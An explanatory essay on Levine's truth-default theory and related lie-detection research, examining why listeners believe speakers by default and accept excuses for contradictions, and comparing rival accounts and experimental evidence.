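# Truth-default theory and why observers accept excuses for contradictions

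## What does truth-default theory say?

Truth-default theory is an account of how people believe and doubt one another and detect lies. Timothy Levine, an American communication researcher, developed it over several decades of experiments on lie detection. His central claim is that people believe what others tell them without asking themselves whether it is true. They ask only when something prompts them to, and if they don't then conclude that it is false, they go back to believing.

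Suppose a man tells his flatmate that he worked late at the office on Tuesday. On Friday he describes a goal from Tuesday's football match as if he had watched it live. "Weren't you at work?" she asks. He says someone had the match on in the office canteen. She accepts this, and they go on talking about the goal. His answer may well be true, but she didn't check it, and he could have given the same answer if he had lied about being at work.

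His two statements contradict each other, and the canteen is an excuse, meaning an explanation that makes a contradiction look innocent, whether or not it is true. The example raises the practical question of whether one exposed contradiction ends a deception or the deceiver can explain it away, and the related question of when a listener is right to accept the explanation. Both questions now also apply to language models (programs trained on large amounts of text), which developers use to judge statements and monitor other AI systems.

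### Lying, truth-bias and truth-default

Levine set out the theory in a 2014 article, *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*. Targow (2020) put the article before the Supreme Court of California in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief*, to argue that jurors need context before they can doubt a witness. Levine's article defines deception as intentionally, knowingly or purposely misleading another person. The speaker need not plan the deception, and may notice it only afterwards or have an unconscious purpose. A lie is a narrower case in which the speaker says something he knows to be false and gives no sign that it is false. Leaving things out, dodging a question, and arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion count as deception but not as lies.

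Under these definitions, communication is honest if it lacks a deceptive purpose, so an honest statement can be wrong or incomplete. If two statements cannot both be true, at least one of them is false, but a speaker who misremembered is still honest. Many excuses, such as "I mixed up the days", admit that a statement was false but attribute it to an honest mistake. The canteen excuse goes further and denies that the two statements ever conflicted.

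The terms truth-bias and truth-default have different meanings. Truth-bias is the tendency to judge more messages honest than actually are. Researchers usually measure it in a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, where any share of "honest" verdicts above 50% indicates bias. Truth-default is a state of mind in which the listener believes a message without considering whether it might be false. People taking a lie-detection test have left that state, because the experimenter has just raised the possibility of lies, but they may still show truth-bias.

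In *When to believe lies*, an essay for general readers, Levine mentions his book and then remarks that, until that sentence, most readers will not have wondered whether he really wrote it. Most will go on believing him even after the thought has been raised. His favourite laboratory example concerns assistants who pose as ordinary participants in psychology experiments. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reports that real participants almost never suspect them, so the detection rate is near zero. This is a researcher's recollection with no count behind it, but it shows what he means by a default, since the participants believe the assistant without ever considering whether they should.

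### From belief to suspicion and back

Levine's 2014 article contains fourteen propositions, and four of them describe what happens in the listener. Applied to the flatmates, the sequence runs like this:

1. The listener believes passively. On Tuesday the flatmate hears "I worked late" and files it as a fact about the evening.
2. Something happens that could make her consider deception. Levine calls this a trigger. A visible motive to lie would do, or a warning from a third person. Here it is the goal.
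3. If the trigger is strong enough, it takes her over a first threshold and she becomes suspicious. Suspicion, for Levine, is suspended belief: she entertains the possibility of a lie and has not decided. A trigger that is too weak leaves her where she was.
4. She evaluates the evidence, searching her memory or looking for more. She may consider what he stood to gain, how he came across, what other people say, whether his story hangs together and whether it fits what she knows.
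5. If the evidence against him is strong enough, she crosses a second threshold and concludes that he lied. If it falls short, she may stay suspicious for a while or slip back into the truth-default. If she finds evidence that clears him, she actively judges him honest.

Levine presumes that the first threshold is more sensitive, so it takes less to make people wonder about a lie than to make them conclude there was one. He also holds that suspicion eventually ends, either because the listener gets enough evidence to infer deceit or because she goes back to believing. None of this has to happen during the conversation, and people often come to suspect a lie well afterward.

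The excuse acts at the fourth step, when the contradiction has made the listener suspicious but she has not yet reached a verdict. A good excuse works as evidence of innocence and convinces her that the speaker was honest. A mediocre one can still succeed, because it only has to keep the evidence against him below the second threshold. If her suspicion does not lead to a verdict, it fades and she goes back to believing him, so he does not need to prove his honesty. Levine does not put it this way, but it follows from the asymmetry in his model.

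Merely asking for an explanation may also make the person who gives it more believable. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine describes a "probing effect", in which people are more likely to believe an answer if the speaker has faced questions than if the speaker gives the identical answer without them. Questioning alone doesn't make their judgments more accurate, though Levine adds that well-chosen questions can.

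Some evidence suggests that listeners return to belief less automatically than Levine's sequence implies. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* describes an experiment, based on that sequence, in which 259 voters reacted to a news interview where a journalist falsely accused a politician of evading a question. Voters generally reacted much the same whether or not the politician refuted the charge, except for those who found the politician's manner either very deceptive or hardly deceptive at all. The result does not apply directly to speakers who contradict themselves, because the trigger here was a journalist's accusation, but it is a reason not to assume that any reply will restore a listener's belief.

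A more basic limitation is that the 2014 article gives the order of events and the direction of drift, but no numbers for either threshold or for how long suspicion lasts. The model therefore cannot predict whether a listener will accept a particular excuse. It also fits either outcome afterward, because the evidence must have been below her threshold if she accepted the excuse and above it if she didn't.

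### How Levine arrived at the theory

The idea goes back to when Levine was a graduate research assistant and his professor, Steven McCornack, wondered whether warning people about possible deception would counteract their truth-bias. In *When lovers become leery*, McCornack and Levine (1990) studied 107 unmarried couples. They expected moderate suspicion to make partners substantially better at detecting each other's deception, and reported that it did under certain conditions.

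Levine kept thinking about another result, that people leaned towards belief even in the high-suspicion condition. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a page on his website, he recalls that he first took this for flawed or lazy thinking, and for the immediate cause of poor lie detection. Over the years he came to nearly the opposite view, that truth-bias is useful and usually leads people to the right conclusion. In a notice from the National Communication Association (2009), his laboratory, which had just made almost 300 video recordings of truthful and deceptive interactions, was still calling its work "Truth-Bias Theory". A colleague, Torsten Reimer, then suggested replacing "bias" with "default", which Levine thought was closer to the idea and less suggestive of a defect. He presented outlines at conferences from 2012, published the article in 2014 and gave the full account in a book, *Duped*,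 in 2019.

Truth-default theory draws on two earlier ideas. The first is the psychologist Dan Gilbert's model of belief, named after the philosopher Spinoza, in which people believe incoming information unless they then actively disbelieve it. Doubt is therefore an extra step, which a listener can fail to take. The second is the philosopher of language Paul Grice's idea that people make sense of what others say by presuming that the speaker is cooperating and trying to be understood. This idea seems especially relevant to excuses, because a listener who presumes cooperation will tend to look for a reading on which an odd remark makes sense, and so may help the deceiver explain it away.

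Levine argues that people believe others by default, even though liars can exploit this, because the alternative is worse. Humans survive by cooperating, which requires efficient communication, and a listener who scrutinised every message could not coordinate with anyone. Believing is also usually correct, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Levine proposes that deterring lies is more efficient than detecting them, whereas many evolutionary accounts assume that humans must have evolved the ability to spot lies because they evolved the ability to tell them. Parents teach children not to lie, and every major religion and most legal systems prohibit deception. These measures limit lying without requiring anyone to detect it on the spot.

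This explanation is plausible, and parts of it rest on data, such as surveys in which most people report few lies. But although Levine argues in the 2014 article that the benefits of the default "vastly outweigh" the drawbacks, he does not measure one against the other. In his 2021 commentary, he recommends suspicion in settings where deception is pervasive or especially harmful.

### How well people tell lies from truths

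The theory had to explain a large and rather strange set of results. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 research reports from 1941 to 2005 on 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages from 16 strangers. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, usually with both picture and sound, and the judges had no polygraph or special training. In most studies exactly half the messages were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

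The judges were correct 54% of the time on average. No group of judges did better than 73% or worse than 31%, and once Bond and DePaulo removed the variation due to chance, the standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points. Bond and DePaulo resist the conclusion that people are hopeless at the task, because the judges' advantage over chance is larger than roughly 60% of the effects that social psychologists have pooled in meta-analyses. In absolute terms, though, the advantage is small. The 54% figure is still the standard reference twenty years later, and *I Told You So!*, a study from January 2026, cites it as well documented.

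The average hides a difference between truths and lies. In the samples that allowed a separate count, judges were right about 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. In full, the verdicts came out as follows:

| | Judged honest | Judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Truths | 61.34% | 38.66% |
| Lies | 52.45% | 47.55% |

So the judges believed more than half of the lies. Levine and his colleagues call the gap in accuracy between truths and lies the veracity effect, and it follows arithmetically from truth-bias. If *b* is the share of all messages in a balanced test that judges call honest, then accuracy on truths minus accuracy on lies equals 2*b* − 1. The judges called 61.34% of truths and 52.45% of lies honest, so *b* is about 56.9%. This gives a gap of 13.8 points, which matches the difference between their 61.34% accuracy on truths and 47.55% accuracy on lies. A judge with no skill who said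 "honest" at random 56.9% of the time would score 56.9% on truths and 43.1% on lies. The real judges did about 4.4 points better on each. Those 4.4 points reflect their ability to tell truths from lies, while the gap between the two accuracies comes from their tendency to say "honest".

Conversely, a judge who called every message false would catch every lie but also accuse every honest speaker, as Schindler and Reinhard (2015) point out in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*. Levine now reads the 1990 experiment this way, following an idea that Hee Sun Park had as a master's student and that the two published with McCornack in 1999. Suspicion makes people catch more lies but disbelieve more truths, and overall the gains and losses cancel. Bond and DePaulo's data fit that reading, because the correlation across studies between the share of "honest" verdicts and overall accuracy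 was −0.008. Whether missed lies or false accusations matter more depends partly on how many of the messages are lies, and a test with equal numbers of lies and truths is a poor guide to how common lies are in ordinary life.

These experiments also leave out most of the information the flatmate had. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges already knew the speakers, and the typical judge saw one short message from each stranger. Such a judge has little chance of catching a speaker in a contradiction, and even less chance of hearing him explain it. Levine argues that outside the laboratory, people discover most lies later, from evidence or a confession, and very few by watching the speaker.

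Using the 54% figure to support a truth-default raises another problem. The experimenters asked every judge for a verdict, so the figures document truth-bias in people who were already thinking about lies. Levine expects belief to be much more common when nobody asks. But people can lean towards "honest" without any default. Schindler and Reinhard attribute the lean to the way people weigh two mistakes. Wrongly accusing a friend can end the friendship, so people avoid it, whereas a police officer has more to fear from believing a liar. They cite studies in which police officers and prisoners show the opposite tendency, a lie-bias. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Chris Street compare truth-default theory with Street's rival account, which holds that people adapt to whatever information they have and predicts much of the same behaviour.

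## Do people really believe by default?

Most lie-detection experiments can't show whether people believe by default, because asking participants to judge whether someone is lying prompts them to consider deception. Levine argues that any direct question about trust, honesty or suspicion has the same effect.

To test fairly whether people were thinking about lies, researchers have to avoid mentioning lies first. They usually let people report whatever was on their minds and count how often deception comes up.

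### Counting doubts that nobody asked for

In *Documenting the Truth-Default*, Clare (2019), working with Levine, looked for assessments of honesty that people made without prompting from the researchers. Clare reported that these were infrequent, as the theory predicts.

In a related experiment published in 2020, Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore showed each participant one of six video clips, which included educational lectures, political speeches, an investigative news report and an over-the-top satire of such a report. Participants then listed their thoughts about the clip, and software searched the lists for words related to deception. Apart from the satire, the clips produced little sign of disbelief. The satire was extremely implausible, and it overcame the default most of the time but not always.

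The political speeches are surprising because a politician has a fairly obvious motive to mislead, and Levine counts a visible motive as a trigger. Either the default is very robust, or a visible motive is a weaker trigger than the theory suggests.

This method has limits. A word search counts only what people write, and a viewer who thought "he's laying it on a bit thick" may not have used any of the search terms. Someone watching a clip also loses nothing if the speaker is lying, whereas the woman who asked her flatmate about the football had to go on living with him. The most serious problem is that a viewer who lists no thoughts about deception may never have considered whether the speaker was honest, as Levine's theory requires, or may have checked so quickly and easily that she had nothing to report.

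Howard (2023), in *The Truth-Default, Diagnostic Utility, and the Value of Contextual Knowledge*, tested the other half of the claim, that triggers push people out of the default. In this doctoral experiment, 361 people recruited online watched two videos. Howard expected a less believable speaker or a less coherent message to make them abandon the default, but the data supported none of the hypotheses. The manipulations may have been too weak. If they were strong enough, the theory doesn't fully explain the default.

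### Does understanding a statement mean believing it?

Dan Gilbert, whose model Levine drew on, goes further than Levine and claims that people cannot help believing a statement at first. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) contrasts Gilbert's model with Descartes's view that the mind first registers a statement and then decides whether to accept it. In Gilbert's model, understanding a statement already means accepting it, and rejecting it takes further time and attention. If Gilbert is right, interrupting people before they can reject a statement should leave them believing things they would otherwise have rejected.

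Gilbert and his colleagues Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this in 1990 using invented words presented as Hopi. Participants read definitions such as "a monishna is a star" and were told shortly after each one whether it was true or false. On some trials a tone sounded and they had to press a button, which distracted them as they processed this information. The interruption made them more likely to later remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. If people neither believed nor disbelieved a statement until they were told whether it was true, the interruption should have caused both kinds of error.

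Later researchers narrowed the claim considerably, and Street (2015) reviews their objections in *ALIED*. The psychologists Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder suggest that the evidence for Gilbert's model comes only from uninformative statements about things people know nothing about, such as monishnas. Listeners who have relevant knowledge can disbelieve quickly. In one experiment that Street cites, people whom the researchers had made distrustful quickly recalled knowledge that conflicted with the speaker's message.

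In another experiment in Street's review, Murray Millar and Karen Millar made people suspicious and then gave some of them a demanding second task. If disbelief takes extra work, the distracted group should have called fewer messages lies. They called 7.4% more of them lies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Street and Kingstone (2016) suggest that distracted people seem to believe more because experimenters demand a verdict before they have had time to form one. They have to guess, and most people guess "true". When Street and Kingstone let distracted participants answer "unsure", the bias towards belief disappeared.

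These results count against the claim that nobody can avoid believing at first. They are less of a problem for Levine, who can accept that disbelief is sometimes quick and still maintain that people don't question what they're told without a trigger. But he also writes in his 2021 commentary that suspicion, doubt and distrust require "activation and cognitive effort". The results are compatible with a need for activation but cast doubt on the need for effort, at least for listeners who already expect lies.

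### Street's alternative, an informed guess

In Chris Street's adaptive lie detector account, listeners have no default. He argues that a listener uses information about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false or the amount of detail in it, and general beliefs, such as that salespeople often lie or that Wayne rarely does. The less she can learn from the statement, the more she relies on the general beliefs. Most people are honest most of the time and most signs of lying are weak, so she will usually guess "honest".

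In their joint comparison, Levine and Street describe this as Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a prior expectation according to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a listener thinks that nine in ten statements in some setting are honest, and she notices a hesitation that is twice as probable from a liar as from an honest speaker (a likelihood ratio of two). Her odds in favour of honesty fall from 9:1 to 9:2, leaving an 82% chance that the speaker is honest. She will say "honest" for every speaker who hesitates this way, so she will show a truth-bias without having any default. If she had expected only three in ten statements to be honest, the same hesitation would leave an 18% chance of honesty, and she would say "lie". If she noticed a sign twenty times as probable from a liar, she should say "lie" in either setting.

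Some evidence supports this. In an experiment by Street and Daniel Richardson, people who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" showed a truth-bias, and the bias was smaller among those who could say they were unsure. In *Inferring others' hidden thoughts*, Street, Bischof and colleagues (2016) taught participants how informative each of four cues was. The cues accompanied between 20% and 80% of truthful statements. The researchers then told participants how most people would behave, and concluded that truth-bias is a sensible guess when the available cues are poor.

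Street points out that people don't always weigh evidence this well. Judges in an experiment by Charles Bond and colleagues were almost perfectly accurate when they knew the speaker's incentive to lie, which in that setup revealed whether he was lying. When the judges could also watch the speaker, their accuracy fell to just under 80%, because they let his behaviour count against better evidence. Street replies that both kinds of evidence concern the particular statement and that his account has no rule for combining them. He is honest about this limitation, but it leaves a fairly large gap in his account.

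The predictions of the two theories separate in the following places:

| Situation | Truth-default theory | Adaptive lie detector account |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has raised the possibility of lying | The listener passively presumes honesty | The listener weighs information, by the same process that could lead to "lie" |
| The listener expects most speakers to lie | Disbelief still needs a trigger | Lie-bias, as quick and easy as truth-bias |
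| Lies become more common | Accuracy falls | Accuracy rises, if judges expect lies and lack good cues |
| Mental effort | Disbelief takes more | The verdict that goes against expectations takes more |

Bond and DePaulo's separate accuracy rates for truths and lies help to explain the third row. If *h* is the share of honest messages and the judges keep the same habits, their overall accuracy is 61.34*h* + 47.55(1 − *h*) per cent. They will be right about 60% of the time when 90% of messages are honest, and about 49% of the time when 10% are. Hee Sun Park and Levine proposed a model of this kind in 2001. Street predicts the opposite pattern among judges who expect lies, with accuracy highest when most speakers are lying.

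The evidence on lie-bias is mixed. Levine reports that he has never seen lie-bias in his own data, even among people he had deliberately made suspicious. Street attributes police officers' lie-bias to their expecting suspects to lie. These observations may be compatible, since an experimenter's warning is a weaker influence than years of interviewing suspects. Street concedes that warnings sometimes reduce truth-bias without producing lie-bias, and suggests that people combine the warning with their existing belief that others are mostly honest.

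Street also complains that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that leads a listener to judge "lie" can be called a trigger afterwards. This seems right, but Street's account has a similar weakness. It doesn't specify which general beliefs a listener will use or how she will combine them, so one can explain almost any lean towards "honest" or "lie" by choosing a suitable belief.

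Levine and Street give different reasons why a weak excuse can succeed. In Levine's theory, the listener's doubt lapses before she reaches a verdict. In Street's, she still thinks most people in this setting are honest, so the same excuse should fail with a listener who expects liars. If Street is right, telling her how common lies are would help a great deal. If Levine is right, keeping her from dropping the question would also help.

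*The Source of the Truth Bias*, a set of four experiments, suggests that belief also depends on whether a statement seems internally consistent. In the first three experiments, judges' truth bias declined, but the decline was unrelated to how much time they had to process the statement. The fourth supported the consistency explanation. If that explanation is right, a contradiction removes one reason to believe the speaker, and a good excuse restores it.

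### Filtering by plausibility and source

The cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier argue on evolutionary grounds that listeners must have some protection against being misled. If listeners believed everything, speakers would benefit from misleading them, and listening would soon stop being worthwhile, yet communication has lasted. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Mercier and colleagues propose that people have mental mechanisms for filtering what others tell them. Some assess whether the source is competent and well disposed, and others check the content against what the listener already believes. This vigilance need not take effort, and they compare it to the way pedestrians on a busy pavement avoid collisions while hardly thinking about it.

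Research with children fits this view reasonably well. Street cites studies in which young children judged characters who did something good to be truth-tellers and characters who did something bad to be liars. By age four, children given better evidence about a particular statement used that evidence instead of believing or disbelieving every statement.

Levine answers the evolutionary problem with deterrence, but his theory seems to need some vigilance too. A conflict with known facts can trigger suspicion only if the listener notices it, which requires her to compare the new statement with what she knows. The woman in the football example wasn't looking for lies, but when she heard about the goal, she remembered that her flatmate had claimed to be at work. Perhaps people constantly check whether statements fit together and only rarely ask whether the speaker is lying. Thought-listing experiments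 could not rule this out, because someone who checks automatically has nothing to write down.

Research on online news fits less well with a general tendency to believe. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 experimental articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of news. Participants were good at the task, rating true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. But they were better at recognising false items as false than true items as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, whereas judges in lie-detection experiments are better at recognising truths than lies. People were also more sceptical of news that went against their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase acceptance of true news than to reduce acceptance of false news.

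This result undermines the idea that people lean towards belief whenever someone asks them to judge, but it doesn't refute the truth-default. The experimenters asked participants to rate accuracy, which raised the question of truth, as in lie-detection studies. A false news item is also not necessarily a lie, and fact-checkers had rejected the false items used here, which may make them easier to spot than a typical lie from a friend. Street's account explains the result more easily, since people who think the internet is full of rubbish should guess "false" more often.

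Even online, people's scepticism depends on a claim's format. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero showed 405 people four health texts, two true and two false, as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Participants generally told true from false, but they found the false texts more credible as ChatGPT conversations or forum posts than as articles. The study used only two false texts, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication, so the size of the effect on other topics is unknown.

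### Does distrust make people more accurate?

Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, suspected that distrust would make people worse at detecting lies. They reasoned that distrust makes people think deliberately, and that deliberate thinkers rely on mistaken folk beliefs about how liars behave, such as that they look away or blink a lot.

In the first of two studies, 93 students watched eight short videos of people denying that they had stolen $100. Half of the people in the videos were lying. One group of students had to squint while watching, to induce distrust, and the other had to open their eyes wide, to induce trust. A pilot study with 24 people suggested that this works, since those who squinted rated faces as less trustworthy, at 3.90 against 4.64 on a seven-point scale.

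The effects in the main studies were very large. Squinting participants rated honest people as more deceptive than liars, by 0.89 standard deviations in the first study and 2.09 in the second, so they did worse than chance. Wide-eyed participants correctly rated liars as more deceptive, by 1.07 standard deviations, although Stel and colleagues had predicted that they wouldn't be able to tell liars from honest people.

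Levine agreed that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest speakers, but he didn't believe that relying on behaviour pushes their accuracy below chance. People who judge by behaviour usually distinguish lies from truths by about 0.4 standard deviations in the right direction, and even training them to look for the wrong cues doesn't push them below chance. He also thought that the proposed mechanism couldn't work. Blinking and looking away are unrelated to lying, so relying on them adds noise, which can reduce accuracy to chance but not below it. Judges would be reliably wrong only if they took a cue strongly associated with honesty as a sign of lying, or the reverse.

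His alternative explanation is that the speakers were unrepresentative. Some honest people seem shifty and some liars seem sincere, and with only eight speakers, a few such people can distort the result. This is a good reason not to generalise from the eight videos, but it doesn't explain why only the squinting group got the speakers backwards when both groups in the first study watched the same people.

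In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) replied that Levine was comparing distrust with suspicion. A suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives, while a distrustful one expects them to be bad, and most of the earlier research concerned suspicion or no manipulation at all. Stel and van Dijk also identified a cue that people do misinterpret. Many people think that liars move their hands more, when liars move them less, and 27.8% of the participants mentioned hand movements.

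The distinction between distrust and suspicion is reasonable. The point about hands seems too weak to explain an effect of two standard deviations, since fewer than a third of participants mentioned hands, and Stel and van Dijk themselves say that false cues explained only part of the result. An independent replication with many more speakers would settle more than further argument. Neither position bears directly on whether people believe by default, because every participant knew that the task was to judge truthfulness.

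A separate question is whether trusting people are more inclined to believe. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (Bertram, Lalot and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three preregistered studies with 679 people. The researchers measured how readily participants trust others and how trustworthy they think people are in general. In a later session, the same participants judged statements that a pretest had shown to be ambiguous. The first study used bare factual claims, such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature". In the second, participants were told that the claims came from earlier participants and judged whether those people were lying. The third used testimony from supposed court witnesses.

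Neither kind of trust predicted belief in any of the three studies. In the first, each extra point on a seven-point scale of readiness to trust multiplied the odds of a "true" verdict by 0.98, which is practically no change. Bertram and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The strongest favoured no effect by 1,235 to 1, but such figures depend heavily on how large an effect the researchers thought possible beforehand. Under their narrowest assumptions, the second and third studies favoured no effect of readiness to trust by only about 9 or 10 to 1, and the second study's data on trust in people generally barely favoured either side. An earlier replication that they cite did find more truth-bias among trusting people, so the question remains open.

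One of the paper's results is awkward for Street's account as well. Bertram and colleagues asked participants what percentage of people they expected to lie to them in any given interaction, and the average answers in the first two studies were about 37%. In both studies, these expectations had no detectable relationship with participants' verdicts. On a simple reading of Street's account, participants who expected more lies should have rejected more statements, especially since the statements gave them so little other information to use.

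## What makes people suspect a lie?

If people's general expectations about lying have so little effect on their verdicts, suspicion of a particular speaker probably needs a more specific cause. Levine's 2014 article lists five kinds of trigger: an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest manner, an internally inconsistent story, a conflict with what the listener knows, and a warning from a third party. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, add that a trigger can also lead someone who is already suspicious to conclude that the speaker lied. The five kinds seem to differ a lot in whether they usually raise suspicion or confirm it.

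### A motive to lie

In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* (2020), Schemmel, Steinhagen and colleagues gave 300 people, nearly all university students, a statement in which a Ms K. accused a coworker of trying to sexually assault her in her office. Some participants first learned that she might want revenge, because the coworker had been promoted ahead of her and she had left his office shouting two days earlier. Others learned that the two got on well and that she had recently been promoted herself. A control group learned nothing about her motives.

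The statement came in three versions. The longest, at 992 words, had many features that psychologists associate with real memories, such as unexpected complications, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps. The researchers removed these in stages to produce versions of 528 and 297 words. The table gives the share of participants who judged each version true.

| | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
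|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to lie | 88% | 59% | 52% |
| No motive to lie | 94% | 91% | 74% |
| No information | 82% | 88% | 84% |

A motive to lie greatly reduced belief, but only when the statement had little detail. Participants in every group rated the least detailed version as the poorest in quality, yet in the control group this made no difference to whether they believed it. They seem to have noticed the weakness but not held it against the speaker unless they had a reason to, which fits Levine's theory well. This also suggests that a detailed excuse could be believed even when the listener knows that the speaker has a motive to lie.

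The experiment has some weaknesses. The participants who read about the motive also read that the coworker denied everything and that another colleague had told the police about the argument, so they received a contradiction and a third party's report along with the motive. Each figure in the table comes from only 31 to 35 people. The researchers wrote the statement, so no verdict was right or wrong, and the study can't show whether knowing about a motive makes people more accurate.

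### Suspecting a lie and discovering one

In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and describe how they found out. About 62% had relied on information from outside the conversation, meaning a third party, physical evidence, a confession, or a conflict with something they already knew. Only 2.4% had relied on the speaker's behaviour alone, and 11.3% had relied on it at least in part. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, note that most of the liars were people the students knew well, and that the students discovered most of the lies hours, weeks or months later.

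Novotny, Carr and colleagues (2018), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, objected that asking how someone discovered a lie invites them to describe the final proof and leave out whatever made them look for it. They asked some students about a lie they had discovered and others about a lie they had suspected, and the answers were very different:

| What the students named | Suspected lies (83 students) | Discovered lies (75 students) |
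|---|---|---|
| The speaker's behaviour | 43.4% | 1.3% |
| Physical evidence | 19.3% | 37.3% |
| Conflict with prior knowledge | 18.1% | 6.7% |
| A third party | 7.2% | 36.0% |
| A confession | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| A combination | 10.8% | 4.0% |

Masip and Sánchez (2019), in *How People Really Suspect Lies*, reanalysed the data from which Novotny and colleagues had concluded that suspicion comes mainly from behaviour. They found that 56.6% of suspected lies involved some information other than behaviour. In a second study with more careful wording, such information made up 62.4% of all the clues mentioned. These results showed that suspicion does not come mainly from behaviour, although behaviour does matter much more for suspecting a lie than for discovering one.

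As the third row of the table shows, students named a conflict with what they already knew for 18% of suspected lies but only 7% of discovered ones. These percentages represent only 15 and 5 students, but they suggest that contradictions more often prompt suspicion than reveal a lie. Third parties, by contrast, rarely prompted suspicion but accounted for more than a third of discoveries.

A diary study by Sánchez and colleagues complicates this. For ten weeks, 25 students filled in a survey whenever they thought they had detected a lie, and they reported 67. They had detected 61% of these without suspecting anything beforehand, and 43% within ten minutes of hearing them. Of the clues that exposed the unsuspected lies, 83% had nothing to do with behaviour. Nearly half of those were evidence, such as a photograph, and 23% were conflicts with what the student knew. So a stark enough contradiction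 can expose a lie at once. When the students suspected a lie first, about a third of the methods they used to check relied on behaviour, but 14 of the 19 methods they picked as most useful did not.

The pattern across these studies is fairly consistent. When Masip and Sánchez pooled the four available, 82% of the clues were non-behavioural and 17% behavioural, although a later replication, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do* (Sánchez and Masip, 2020), did not find the difference. All of the studies share a serious gap because they cover only lies that people believe they caught, which leaves out deceivers whose excuses worked. Nobody checked whether the supposed lies were real either, so some may be false alarms.

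When a third party warns that someone is lying, the listener has to decide whether to trust the person giving the warning. In the first experiment reported in *The power of political journalists as deception detectors*, 209 voters watched a journalist accuse a politician of deception, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Their view of the politician depended on whether they thought the journalist had a motive to deceive. General warnings may help more. *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit* summarises a survey of people who had narrowly escaped fraud, in which respondents credited their escape to knowing about fraud about half the time. Because these are their own explanations, they are weak evidence about causes.

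There is less evidence that incoherence alone triggers suspicion. In Howard's experiment, varying a message's coherence had no effect, but the experiments on the source of truth-bias did link belief to consistency. Levine holds that a story's fit with outside facts is a better sign of honesty than its internal consistency. This seems right, since a liar can keep a story consistent by remembering it, but can't make it fit facts he doesn't know about.

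### Why demeanour misleads

*The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* describes a survey in which most respondents in 51 of 58 countries mistakenly believed that liars look away.

Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, argues that replacing the folk cues with better ones would overlook how people come across. Cues occur in clusters, which he calls demeanours, such as seeming confident, friendly or nervous. Demeanour varies a great deal between people and, for most of them, has little to do with whether they are lying. Observers may therefore doubt an honest autistic person or believe a confident extrovert who is lying. Levine says that he himself has no visual memory, so he can't describe a scene he witnessed in visual detail, and an interviewer who counted details would doubt him.

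Judges do slightly better than chance even though demeanour is misleading. Levine suggests this is because a few people are terrible liars who nearly always give themselves away, while the rest are indistinguishable from honest speakers. Suppose half the messages are lies, and judges always catch the transparent liars but guess at random about everyone else. If *t* is the share of liars who are transparent, overall accuracy is 50% plus a quarter of *t*. To reach the usual 54%, *t* has to be 16%, or about one liar in six. On this view, judges beat chance because of these few liars rather than a slight ability to read people in general, and practice at reading people won't help much with the other liars.

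People judge honesty more accurately when they can compare what a speaker says with what they know about the situation, which Levine calls judging content in context. Across eight experiments by Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw, which Sánchez and colleagues summarise, people who could only observe the speaker were right 57% of the time, and people who also had relevant background information were right 75% of the time. Familiarity with the topic can also help. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) mentions a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

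Observing a speaker's behaviour can make people worse at detecting lies even when they have good information, as it did for the judges in Charles Bond's experiment who knew the speaker's incentives. Judges who had only the speaker's behaviour scored 51%, about the same as guessing. Real motives are rarely as informative as the incentives in that experiment, but the result is still a good argument for not watching the speaker's face.

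Levine therefore advises interviewers to investigate before interviewing. They can then ask for details they can check, and reconsider how plausible an answer is as they learn more facts.

### Questions that help and questions that don't

Questioning a suspected liar tends to make the speaker seem more honest to both the questioner and onlookers, which is known as the probing effect. Levine and McCornack (2001) consider three explanations in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*.

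The first explanation is behavioural adaptation, in which speakers notice that someone doubts them and work harder at seeming honest. Levine and McCornack criticised this idea in 1996, and its proponents replied the same year in *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction*. The second is that questioning makes listeners more confident in what they already think, which is usually that the speaker is honest. The third is that listeners follow a rule of thumb, roughly that a speaker who has withstood questioning is probably telling the truth.

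Behavioural adaptation can't be the whole explanation, because the effect appears even when observers hear an identical answer with and without the question. That leaves confidence and the rule of thumb. If either is responsible, demanding an explanation for a contradiction could itself make the person asking more inclined to believe the answer. The rule of thumb is reasonable, but it works only if a liar would have found the question hard to answer.

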